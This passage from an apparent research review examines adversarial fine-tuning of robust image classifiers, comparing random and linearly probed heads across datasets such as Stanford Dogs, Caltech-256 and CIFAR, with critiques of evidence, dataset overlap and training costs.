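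In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it stayed close to chance for a long time. Ngnawé and colleagues counted learning as having started when clean validation accuracy passed 5%. In 50-epoch runs, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. Larger attack budgets lengthened the delay, and some runs never reached 5%. Longer delays went with larger final losses in accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

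This strong correlation does not show that the delay causes the loss. A run that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy, almost by definition. A difficult task could also slow the start and lower the final accuracy independently. Still, the delay could plausibly contribute to the loss, because the learning rate declined along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. A network that started learning at epoch 30 had fewer epochs left and made smaller updates in them. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

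Random heads cannot be the only cause of the failures. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust backbones from random heads, with the same attack and number of epochs. On FGVC-Aircraft at 4/255, four standard backbones ended with clean accuracies between 6.4% and 8.4%, while robust backbones of the same four architectures ended between 63.0% and 78.3%. A random head may still worsen the results for a standard backbone.

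Another of their experiments nearly tests whether a head fitted to clean images avoids the problem. They fine-tuned all of Swin's weights on clean Stanford Cars images, then switched abruptly to attacks at 4/255 for the rest of the 50 epochs.

| Clean epochs before the switch | Final clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 64.2 |
| 12 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 0.8 |

Five clean epochs helped slightly. After 12 or 25 clean epochs, validation accuracy collapsed at the switch to adversarial training and never recovered, finishing near the chance level of 0.5% for 196 classes. In these longer runs, the head already fitted the clean task well when the attacks began, but this did not protect the network. Raising ε gradually after the clean epochs avoided the collapse.

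The two-stage recipe freezes the backbone during linear probing, but this experiment let it change during the clean epochs, which may have made it more fragile. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their standard transformer on clean images of Caltech-256, accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, even though clean accuracy reached about 90%. The learning rate may also have been too high for a network that already fitted the task, since Ngnawé and colleagues had tuned it for runs with attacks from the first epoch.

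### Conflicting gradients

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that clean and adversarial losses conflict near a standard backbone, meaning that a weight change that reduces one increases the other. This happens in the linear example when the output is below the label of 1 and the weight on the second input is zero or positive. Increasing that weight by a small amount $h$ reduces the clean error by $0.1h$, because $x_2 = 0.1$, but adds $0.3h$ to the damage an attacker can do, so the worst-case error rises by $0.2h$. The errors conflict here because the second input is smaller than ε, the most an attacker can change it. The first input is 1, well above ε, so the same increase in its weight reduces both errors.

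Their evidence is a set of loss curves for Swin on Stanford Cars at 4/255. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the clean loss but increased the adversarial loss. Adversarial fine-tuning from the start made little progress in reducing the adversarial loss for the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss was almost equal to it during that period. The losses would also be nearly equal if the network's output hardly depended on the image, like the constant output in the linear model. The curves are compatible with conflicting gradients, but they do not measure the angle between the gradients.

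Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) had measured that angle in *AutoLoRa*. They trained with a joint loss that combined cross-entropy on the clean image with a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions. For each training image, they calculated the backbone's gradient from each part of the loss and took the cosine between the two. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. The average cosines were very low on CUB-200 and on DTD, a collection of texture photographs. TWINS, a competing method that adds a copy of the network with frozen pretraining statistics in its normalisation layers, had higher cosines and higher robust accuracy.

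These measurements support Ngnawé and colleagues' explanation only indirectly. Xu and colleagues used robust backbones, pretrained adversarially at 4/255, so conflicting gradients are not unique to standard backbones. The penalty in their loss also does not depend on the correct label and is zero for a network that makes the same prediction for every image, so some conflict with the clean loss is unsurprising. Plain adversarial training uses cross-entropy on attacked images, which still rewards predicting the correct label, so its gradients may align better with the clean ones.

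AutoLoRa, Xu and colleagues' remedy, sends clean images through an additional low-rank branch and updates the main backbone only with the adversarial part of the loss. They discard the branch after training. They tested AutoLoRa and the joint loss on ResNet-18 backbones pretrained at different budgets, always starting from a random head. The table gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255, in per cent.

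| Pretraining budget | CIFAR-100, joint loss | CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa | DTD, joint loss | DTD, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 30.6 / 13.3 | 56.4 / 27.2 | 23.9 / 7.2 | 26.5 / 9.6 |
| 1/255 | 55.4 / 26.3 | 59.4 / 30.0 | 47.1 / 23.6 | 46.2 / 24.4 |
| 4/255 | 58.6 / 30.1 | 62.1 / 32.7 | 47.9 / 23.5 | 48.7 / 27.3 |

On CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa removed most of the standard backbone's disadvantage. On DTD it removed very little, and a standard backbone still finished more than 20 points behind a robust one in clean accuracy. The amount of data may explain the difference, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and DTD only 2,760. Separating the two losses is therefore not always enough to make a standard backbone competitive. The improvement on CIFAR-100 also cannot be attributed to separation alone, because AutoLoRa changes the adversarial loss and adjusts the learning rate and loss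 weights automatically.

The backbone's initial robustness made a large difference when every run started with a random head. On DTD with the joint loss, adversarial pretraining with a budget of only 1/255 nearly doubled clean accuracy and more than tripled robust accuracy, although fine-tuning used a budget eight times larger.

None of these experiments varied the starting head. Probing could reduce the conflict between the clean and adversarial losses by removing the error caused by a badly fitted head. But it would not change the frozen features, and if those respond strongly to small perturbations, the two losses can still require different changes to the backbone.

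### Measurements of the features themselves

Ngnawé and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning distorts task-relevant features and so delays learning, but they infer this from accuracy and loss. A direct test would compare the backbone's features before and after adversarial fine-tuning, as Kumar and colleagues did for ordinary fine-tuning.

The nearest measurements come from work on keeping clean accuracy high during adversarial training. In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) trained a network on clean images, then fine-tuned it adversarially on the same task. The network kept its trained head, so no random head could damage the features. They report that the features of clean images still drifted gradually from their original values, and they attribute the drift to the difference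 between the distributions of clean and attacked images. A well-fitted head therefore does not keep a standard backbone's features in place under an adversarial loss. The work does not address whether a random head would have moved them further.

Suzuki and colleagues limited the drift in two ways. They added a penalty on the distance between the new network's features for an attacked image and the original network's features for the clean version. They also tracked how far the features of each clean training image had moved, and replaced the attack on that image with random noise when the distance exceeded a threshold. A higher threshold gave more robustness and a lower one gave more clean accuracy, so holding the clean features closer to their original values reduced robustness. This fits the linear example, where some of the change to a fragile backbone is useful.

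Adversarial fine-tuning also causes large changes in the features of CLIP, an image-and-text model, even without a random head. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with text features for the class names. TeCoA, an adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, uses these text features as the head from the start. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compares the original image encoder with several fine-tuned versions, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is a similarity score that, unlike Euclidean distance, ignores rotation and overall scale. It equals 1 when two sets of features otherwise arrange the same images in the same way. Similarity fell sharply in the middle layers, blocks 4 to 8, and fell most for methods trained with larger perturbation budgets, including TeCoA.

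*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that, as training progressed, CLIP's weights moved further from their pretrained values under adversarial fine-tuning than under ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. Distance between weights is a cruder measure than distance between features, because some weight changes hardly affect the features and others affect them greatly.

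A literature search found no experiment that measured feature distance or CKA during adversarial fine-tuning from both random and probed heads. The claim that the two-stage recipe reduces distortion is therefore an inference from accuracy and from measurements on clean data. Hua and colleagues propose the adversarially probed head to inherit as much robustness as possible from pretraining. Higher robust accuracy after fine-tuning would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which the probed head starts closer to a good solution and the lower learning rate used with it accounts for the rest of the improvement.

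Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning the same backbone from both heads at the same learning rates and tracking the features of clean and attacked images separately. If the features of attacked images moved towards those of their clean versions while the clean features stayed in place, the backbone would be gaining robustness without losing what it had learned in pretraining. The average distance that features moved across all images could not distinguish this from distortion.

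## How much does a probed head gain on a robust backbone, and on which datasets?

On a robust backbone, a well-fitted head can remove much of the error on both attacked and clean images, so probing before adversarial fine-tuning should be most likely to help there. Hua and colleagues tested this on five datasets. When they fine-tuned all the weights, starting with a head probed on adversarial images instead of a random head raised average PGD-10 accuracy by 6.2 points. Two thirds of that gain came from Stanford Dogs, whose 120 breeds were among the pretraining classes.

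### Robust features under a new head

Before this recipe existed, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* that a network can stay robust when its head is replaced. They took networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, reinitialised the last few layers, and retrained only those layers on clean images. When they retrained just the head and the normalisation layer before it, the CIFAR-10 network kept its original accuracy of about 46% under 20-step PGD. As they retrained more layers, robust accuracy dropped suddenly and eventually reached zero. They concluded that the robustness came mainly from the features, not the head.

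Only part of the robustness carried over to new tasks. Shafahi and colleagues trained a head on clean CIFAR-10 images, using frozen features from a robust ImageNet network, and measured 22.7% accuracy under PGD at 5/255. A network of the same architecture reached 53.1% after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself, so adversarial fine-tuning can still add a lot of robustness on a task like this. The network with frozen features was more accurate on clean images, at 88.3% against 82.0%.

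In the same work, Shafahi and colleagues tested an early version of training the head first, but with clean images in both stages. They moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, trained only the head for the first half of the run, then trained all the weights at a lower learning rate. They added a penalty for moving the features away from their original values. When the penalty was close to zero, robust accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 17.7% for a network whose features stayed frozen throughout. Training the head first therefore did not preserve robustness by itself. Preserving it would have required either a penalty strong enough to hold the features in place, which lowered clean accuracy, or adversarial images in the second stage.

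### The comparison on five datasets

Hua and colleagues used adversarial images in both stages. Their backbone was a Swin-B adversarially pretrained on ImageNet-1k at 4/255, and they fine-tuned and tested it with PGD at 8/255. Each stage of fine-tuning lasted up to 20 epochs on the two CIFAR datasets, 40 on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs, and 60 on CUB-200. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method and dataset. They also used early stopping, keeping the weights from the epoch with the best validation result, because robust accuracy often peaks before adversarial training ends.

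The table gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-10 accuracy, in per cent. The middle column shows results for adversarial linear probing with no second stage.

| Dataset | End to end, random head | Probe alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
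| CUB-200 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 |

Average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others. The recipe did at least as well as end-to-end fine-tuning on every dataset and measure, and it never reduced clean accuracy.

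The gains were smaller for the parameter-efficient methods. Probing first raised average PGD-10 accuracy by 0.9 points for Adapter, 2.2 for LoRA and 0.5 for Bias. Averaged over these three methods and full fine-tuning, the gain was 3.88 points in clean accuracy and 2.44 in PGD-10 accuracy. (The caption of the main results table has these two figures the wrong way round, but the abstract's order matches the table's own numbers.)

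Probing first lowered PGD-10 accuracy on CUB-200 by 1.5 points for Adapter, 2.9 for LoRA and 4.2 for Bias. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Adapter and LoRA were almost unchanged and Bias fell by 2.7 points. Hua and colleagues describe the recipe as comparable or better on the datasets where probing alone does poorly, which is true of full fine-tuning but overstates the result for Bias on CUB-200.

### Where the gain comes from

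The next table shows how many percentage points full fine-tuning gained from a probed head on each dataset. The CIFAR training set sizes include any images later set aside for validation. The last column compares the recipe with the better of end-to-end fine-tuning and the probe alone on that dataset.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Clean gain | PGD-10 gain | AutoAttack gain | PGD-10 gain over the better single stage |
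|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 1.4 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1.89 | 1.76 | 0.9 | 1.76 |
| Caltech-256 | 57 | 6.43 | 6.29 | 7.8 | 0.95 |
| CUB-200 | about 27 | 3.45 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Stanford Dogs | 90 | 25.70 | 20.78 | 31.0 | 0.12 |

Without Stanford Dogs, the average PGD-10 gain falls from 6.2 points to 2.6, and the average clean gain from 7.7 to 3.2.

The last column matters to anyone who has already trained a probe, since the recipe's first stage produces one. The recipe's average advantage in PGD-10 accuracy over the better single stage is only 1.0 point. Much of its gain over end-to-end fine-tuning on Caltech-256, and nearly all of it on Stanford Dogs, comes from the frozen backbone, which beat end-to-end fine-tuning on both datasets. On the other three datasets, the frozen backbone did much worse than end-to-end fine-tuning, and the second stage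 recovered that loss and a little more.

The strongest evidence for combining the stages comes from Caltech-256. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy was 62.6% with end-to-end fine-tuning, 65.7% with the probe alone and 70.4% with the full recipe, which also had the highest clean accuracy.

The smallest gains may not be reliable. Hua and colleagues report one figure per setting, without error bars. On CUB-200, the PGD-10 gain of 0.48 points is a net difference of about 28 images in a test set of roughly 5,800, and a different random seed could plausibly change the result by that much. The 3.45-point gain in clean accuracy on CUB-200 is easier to believe.

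### The result on Stanford Dogs

The second stage hardly changed the Stanford Dogs network. Clean accuracy (91.55%) and AutoAttack accuracy (73.5% at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255) were the same before and after it. This stage used a lower learning rate than full fine-tuning did on any other dataset. The 20.78-point gain is therefore the difference between training only the head and training the whole network from a random head.

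The gain also looks larger under PGD than under a stronger attack of the same size. At 8/255, the advantage over end-to-end fine-tuning shrinks from 20.78 points under PGD-10 to 10.8 under AutoAttack. Accuracy is almost 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 for the two-stage network, but less than 5 points lower for the end-to-end one. This could be because probing tends to produce larger head weights, and large class scores can weaken PGD's gradients. Hua and colleagues do not report the size of the head's weights, so this is a guess.

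On this dataset, Adapter, LoRA and Bias work better than full fine-tuning as the second stage. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they reached between 37.0% and 38.4% after probing, compared with 30.9% for probing followed by full fine-tuning. All four parameter-efficient methods beat that 30.9% even from random heads, scoring between 32.4% and 36.3%. With Adapter, LoRA and Bias, the network was also more robust after the second stage than after probing alone.

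Hua and colleagues suggest that the probe does well at 4/255 and poorly at 8/255 because the backbone's pretraining used the smaller budget. That is plausible, since a probe cannot make the features resist larger perturbations. It also means that using 4/255 for the main AutoAttack comparison on Stanford Dogs favours networks that stay close to the pretrained backbone.

Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found a smaller gain when they independently repeated the recipe in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* They mainly studied a faster single-step attack, but for this test they used PGD on a robust Swin-B from the same public collection. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy was 24.5% for adversarial fine-tuning from a random head, 34.2% for the probe alone and 36.6% for probing followed by fine-tuning. When they trained and tested at 4/255, the figures were 39.3%,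 69.0% and 64.6%, so fine-tuning after the probe lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

At 8/255, the two groups' end-to-end results agree to within a third of a point, but Zhao and Bagchi's probe scored 11 points lower than Hua and colleagues'. The cause is unclear. Zhao and Bagchi used a different optimiser, and they reported the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which should have raised their figures. Their repetition supports a large gain on Stanford Dogs, but one closer to 12 points than to 21.

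### Overlap with the pretraining data

Stanford Dogs is an unusual test of transfer from ImageNet. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues built it from ImageNet pictures of 120 dog breeds, as described in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. All of these breeds are also classes in ImageNet-1k, where *Pelee* (2018) counts 150,466 training images of them. Hua and colleagues had 10,800 training images from Stanford Dogs after setting some aside for validation. Their backbone had therefore already learned to tell the same breeds apart under attack, from about 14 times as many labelled images as they had for the new task.

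During pretraining, the backbone learned features that separate these breeds, and it kept them when the pretraining head was discarded. A linear probe only had to use those features to separate the breeds again. End-to-end fine-tuning from a random head could mostly make the features worse. The overlap with the pretraining classes explains both why the probe was so accurate and why the second stage didn't improve its accuracy.

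Some Stanford Dogs test images may also have been in the pretraining set, because both datasets draw on the same pool of pictures. If so, the probe's accuracy on that test set overstates how well it would do on new photographs of dogs. The overlap in individual images is much smaller for CIFAR. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that 229 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates in the ImageNet training set, and that removing them lowered a fine-tuned network's accuracy from 87.7% to 87.5%.

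An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues gives some idea of how much shared classes matter. They split CIFAR-100 at random into two halves of 50 classes, trained a robust network on one half, then froze its features and trained a new head on clean images. With a head for the other 50 classes, the network reached 58.5% clean accuracy and 15.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With a head for the same 50 classes, it reached 65.0% and 25.2%. Both halves had the same image size and source, so the nine-point difference in robust accuracy is due mostly to whether the backbone had already seen the classes and training images, though the halves may also differ somewhat in difficulty.

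This does not invalidate the Stanford Dogs result, which shows that end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning can ruin features that already fit the task. People often adapt networks to tasks that, like this one, resemble part of the pretraining data. But the result is weak evidence about tasks with new classes, and an average over five datasets should not depend on it so heavily.

### Inherited robustness and transferred accuracy

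Hua and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the pretrained features suit each task. They argue that a fine-tuned network inherits some of its robustness from pretraining and gains the rest from adversarial images during fine-tuning. To estimate the inherited part, they fine-tuned the robust backbone on clean images only and then attacked it.

On Caltech-256, a head trained on clean images reached 47.1% PGD-10 accuracy and adversarial probing raised this to 54.5%, so most of the probe's robustness came from the backbone. Full fine-tuning reached 49.1% with adversarial training but only 0.2% with clean images. On CIFAR-10, the clean probe reached 21.9% and the adversarial probe 37.3%, well below the 59.1% of full adversarial fine-tuning, so the frozen features were not well suited to this dataset.

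The estimate probably understates how much full adversarial fine-tuning preserves from pretraining, because training on adversarial images encourages a network to keep its robust features and training on clean images does not. Robust backbones also end up far more robust than standard ones when both start from a random head, which would be hard to explain if adversarial fine-tuning erased everything from pretraining.

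To predict when probing would work, Hua and colleagues defined transferred accuracy as

$$T_{\text{acc}} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{full}}}{A_{\text{full}}},$$

where $A_{\text{probe}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ are the clean accuracies of linear probing and full fine-tuning, both on clean images. Transferred robustness is the same ratio with PGD-10 accuracy after adversarial training in place of clean accuracy. A negative value means that probing did worse than full fine-tuning.

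The accuracies reported for Swin-B give a transferred accuracy of about −8% and a transferred robustness of about −37% on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256 they give −3% and +11%, so probing can do slightly worse on clean data and still do better under attack. Across 51 models on the five datasets, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between the two measures, and transferred robustness became positive when transferred accuracy approached zero. This suggests that practitioners can first compare a probe with full fine-tuning on clean images, which takes little compute. If the probe comes close, an adversarial probe is likely to do well.

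The correlation rests on less data than it seems to. Each data point is a pair of runs, and on CIFAR-10 Hua and colleagues combined each of five fully fine-tuned settings with each of six probing settings, so 30 points come from 11 settings. Points that share a model are not independent, and the full set of points covers only five datasets. Hua and colleagues also matched the clean and adversarial runs by hyperparameters, so a bad learning rate could lower both measures at once and strengthen the correlation.

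More importantly, the correlation concerns the probe alone, not the two-stage recipe. Transferred robustness is highest on Stanford Dogs, followed by Caltech-256, and the recipe also gains most over end-to-end fine-tuning on these two datasets. Of the other three, CUB-200 has the best transferred robustness (−22%, against −29% for CIFAR-100 and −37% for CIFAR-10) but the smallest PGD-10 gain from the recipe. Where the features do not fit the task, a probe's success is a poor guide to how good a starting point its head will be.

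### Does the recipe help more with less data?

The five datasets do not show a larger gain from probing when the training set is smaller. One might expect this pattern because a random head takes many updates to fit, and a small dataset gives the backbone little information with which to repair the damage done in the meantime. But CUB-200, which has the smallest training set of the five both in total and per class, had the smallest PGD-10 gain. Its gains in clean accuracy and under AutoAttack were in the middle. CUB-200 has 11,788 images in all, according to *Towards Accurate Knowledge Transfer via Target-awareness Representation Disentanglement* (2020), and about half of them are for training.

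Results on a still smaller dataset also suggest that size is not the main factor. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned Swin-B on Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower and, in their split, 2,040 training images. At 8/255, the probe alone reached 41.6% PGD-10 accuracy and end-to-end fine-tuning reached 48.4%. The probe did better than fine-tuning on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs, which are both several times larger. Zhao and Bagchi did not run the two-stage recipe on Flowers, so its gain there is unknown.

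Shrinking one dataset while keeping everything else the same isolates the effect of size. Comparisons between datasets cannot do this, because the datasets also differ in their classes, image quality and resemblance to ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues shrank CIFAR-100 to between 5 and 250 training images per class and used a robust ImageNet backbone. They compared training a head on clean images over frozen features with adversarial fine-tuning. With very few images per class, the frozen backbone was better on both clean and attacked images. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust than the frozen backbone but still had lower clean accuracy. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 led to the same overall conclusion.

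Dataset size therefore matters when the task is held fixed, but this experiment compared only the two single-stage methods. If the probe's advantage over end-to-end fine-tuning grows as data become scarcer, the two-stage recipe's advantage over end-to-end fine-tuning should grow too, while its second stage should add less to the probe. No known experiment has tested this by varying the number of images per class for the full recipe. Khosla and colleagues defined standard subsets of Stanford Dogs for this kind of study, with 15, 30, 60 or 100 training images per class and ten random draws of each smaller subset. But Stanford Dogs overlaps with ImageNet, so Caltech-256 or CIFAR-100 would be a better choice.

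### Learning rates, training time and overfitting

Some of the probed head's gain over the random head could come from differences other than their starting weights. For example, Hua and colleagues searched a wider range of learning rates after probing.

For full fine-tuning, the wider search probably gave the recipe little unfair advantage. On four of the five datasets, the random head's search also included the learning rate chosen after probing, but a higher rate did better on validation. The recipe used one of the extra values only on Stanford Dogs. A lower rate would probably not have helped the random head there either, because its best rate was not the lowest in its search.

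A more serious limitation of the search is that end-to-end fine-tuning used one base rate for both the head and the backbone, although they need very different rates. When Hua and colleagues trained the head alone on Stanford Dogs, its best base rate was 1, which is 2,000 times the rate it received in end-to-end fine-tuning. With a shared rate, either a random head learns very slowly or the backbone takes steps that are too large for it. The two-stage recipe avoids this conflict by training the head separately. End-to-end fine-tuning with a much higher rate for the head might also avoid it, and Kumar and colleagues tried this on clean images with partial success. Without a comparison to this alternative, it is unclear whether the gain is specific to the two-stage recipe or would come from any method that lets the head learn faster than the backbone.

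The recipe also trains for longer, because it trains the head for a full run and then fine-tunes for another. On Stanford Dogs, it gets up to 80 epochs, compared with 40 for end-to-end fine-tuning. The main comparison has no end-to-end run with the combined number of epochs. A longer end-to-end run might close part of the gap on the CIFAR datasets, where the gain is under two points and end-to-end training lasts only 20 epochs. It seems less likely to help on Stanford Dogs, where overfitting was already a problem.

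A model overfits in adversarial training when its loss keeps falling on training images but rises on attacked validation images. In Hua and colleagues' loss curves for Adapter on Stanford Dogs, fine-tuning from a random head overfitted. When adversarial probing came first, the validation loss fell during probing and fell further during fine-tuning. They suggest that probing avoids overfitting because the features do not change, and that the probed head then permits a smaller learning rate.

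The curves cover only one method on one dataset, the one where the frozen features already fit the task, so they do not show whether probing reduces overfitting in full fine-tuning or on a task like CUB-200, where the features have to change. Early stopping also limits how much overfitting can explain, because the reported accuracies come from the epoch with the best validation result, not the last one. Overfitting could still lower them if it begins before the network has learned all it can.

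How well the end-to-end baseline is tuned can affect the apparent benefit of probing more than any of these details. With a robust ViT-B backbone on Caltech-256, Hua and colleagues measured 36.7% PGD-10 accuracy for end-to-end fine-tuning and 48.2% for the probe alone. Zhao and Bagchi ran the same comparison with the same architecture and attack budget, and measured 46.2% for end-to-end fine-tuning and 46.4% for the probe. The two probe results differ by about two points, while the end-to-end results differ by more than nine. With Swin-B, which Hua and colleagues use for their main results, the two groups' end-to-end figures on Caltech-256 are only a point apart.

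The comparison with earlier methods has a similar weakness, since the backbones differ. Hua and colleagues claim a new state of the art because the recipe averages 46.25% under PGD-10 on Swin-B, compared with 36.41% for TWINS and 39.32% for AutoLoRa. They took the TWINS and AutoLoRa figures from the original papers, which used ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Swin-B fine-tuned end to end from a random head already scored 40.04%, more than either method. Since they did not run TWINS or AutoLoRa on Swin-B, or the recipe on ResNet-50, the figures do not establish which method is better. The comparison between random and probed heads on Swin-B is much stronger evidence for the recipe because the backbone and attack are the same for both.

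## Should the head be probed on clean or adversarial images, and what does it cost?

On a robust backbone, an adversarial probe gives a better starting head than a clean one, but it nearly doubles the training time. A clean probe adds about 5% and, with full fine-tuning, gives about three fifths of the robustness gain on Caltech-256 and about an eighth on CIFAR-10. Using an attack that needs less compute removes most of the adversarial probe's added training time and, in the one test so far, loses little accuracy.

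### Four starting heads

Hua and colleagues compared a random head with heads from adversarial probing, clean probing and logistic regression. The last two solve nearly the same problem, because a linear head trained with cross-entropy is a logistic regression, but they differ in computation. Ordinary statistics software can fit a logistic regression to stored feature vectors, so the frozen backbone has to compute them only once. A clean probe usually passes every image through the backbone in every epoch.

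The table gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-10 accuracy at 8/255, in per cent, after adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Starting head | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.02 / 59.12 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| Clean probe | 93.34 / 59.34 | 83.23 / 52.85 |
| Adversarial probe | 94.18 / 60.85 | 83.78 / 55.42 |

On Caltech-256, the clean probe accounts for 3.72 of the 6.29 points gained in PGD-10 accuracy (59%) and 91% of the gain in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it accounts for 0.22 of the 1.73 points gained in PGD-10 accuracy (13%), a net difference of 22 test images, which could easily be chance.

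These shares do not hold for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, the clean probe gave 18% of the PGD-10 gain for Adapter, 24% for Bias and 29% for LoRA, although clean accuracy was about a point higher for all three than with the adversarial probe. On CIFAR-10, it gave about three quarters of the gain for LoRA and four fifths for Bias, while Adapter gained nothing from either probe. The "three fifths" figure is a single result, and two datasets with one run per setting are too few to establish a general rule.

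Fine-tuning also removes most of the difference in robust accuracy between the two probed heads. Before fine-tuning, the head probed on adversarial images leads the one probed on clean images by 15.4 points of PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on Caltech-256. After full fine-tuning, the lead is 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on Caltech-256.

Attacks during probing can affect only the head, and a condition proved by Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, makes clear what the head can contribute. A perturbation $\delta$ cannot change a correct prediction $y$ if, for every other class $j$,

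$$\|g_B(x+\delta)-g_B(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|v_y-v_j\|_2}.$$

The left side is how far the perturbation moves the features, which is fixed when the backbone is frozen. The right side is the distance from the image's features to the boundary between the two classes, which depends on the head. A clean probe places the boundaries to separate unperturbed features. The loss for an adversarial probe also favors keeping them out of an attack's reach. The condition is very conservative. With a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and a clean-probed head for CIFAR-10, 11.3% of images met it, but 42.2% survived PGD at 8/255.

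Hua and colleagues compared all four heads for speed and robustness on Stanford Dogs. Adversarial probing gave the most robust networks but took the longest. Clean probing and logistic regression both improved on a random head and took little extra time. Before adversarial fine-tuning, the three fitted heads had similar clean accuracy, at 92.8% for the clean probe, 92.1% for logistic regression and 91.6% for the adversarial probe. The backbone had already learned these dog breeds in pretraining, so any well-fitted head should do well here. Clean probing and logistic regression may therefore help less on other tasks.

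### Where the time goes

Zhao and Bagchi timed each stage separately on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, using a robust Swin-B and 40 epochs on Caltech-256. Hua and colleagues used the same architecture and maximum number of epochs, so the next table lists Zhao and Bagchi's times beside Hua and colleagues' accuracies. Each total is the sum of the stage times.

| First stage | First stage (min) | Total with PGD fine-tuning (min) | PGD-10 accuracy (%) |
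|---|---|---|---|
| None (random head) | 0 | 810 | 49.1 |
| Clean probe | 43 | 853 | 52.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 719 | 1,529 | 55.4 |

The clean probe buys 3.7 points for 43 minutes, and replacing it with an adversarial probe buys another 2.6 for over 11 hours.

Adversarial probing is slow because most of the computation goes into the attack. With PGD-7, each weight update takes seven forward and backward passes through the network to build the perturbation, then one more to train on it. Freezing the backbone only saves part of that last pass. A clean probe needs no backward pass through the backbone, and its features can be stored. An adversarial probe cannot reuse stored features because the attack changes whenever the head does.

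Hyperparameter tuning adds to the compute required. For full fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues' search grid has 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay from a random head and 24 after probing, plus 16 for the probe itself. Repeating the whole search would therefore take 40 runs per dataset with probing, instead of 16 without it.

### Single-step attacks in each stage

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces PGD's small steps with one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Training on these single-step examples can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks such as PGD.

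Zhao and Bagchi found that overfitting was much less of a problem when they started from a robust backbone. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Caltech-256 with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no PGD accuracy. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a robust Swin-B on the same dataset, training was stable at 4/255 and 8/255, and overfitting began only at 12/255. Linear probing stayed stable even at 32/255. They suggest that frozen features keep the network from reaching the degenerate solutions that cause the collapse. Two existing remedies, starting the attack from a random point and adding a penalty that aligns nearby gradients, did not improve average robustness, and the penalty took 51% more time.

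They then tried FGSM and PGD in each stage of the recipe on Stanford Dogs, with full fine-tuning in the second stage. Training and testing used the same budget.

| Attack in probing | Attack in fine-tuning | PGD-10 accuracy at 4/255 (%) | PGD-10 accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 64.64 | 36.56 | 749 |
| PGD | FGSM | 64.63 | 35.47 | 465 |
| FGSM | PGD | 65.73 | 37.35 | 466 |
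| FGSM | FGSM | 64.56 | 35.34 | 182 |

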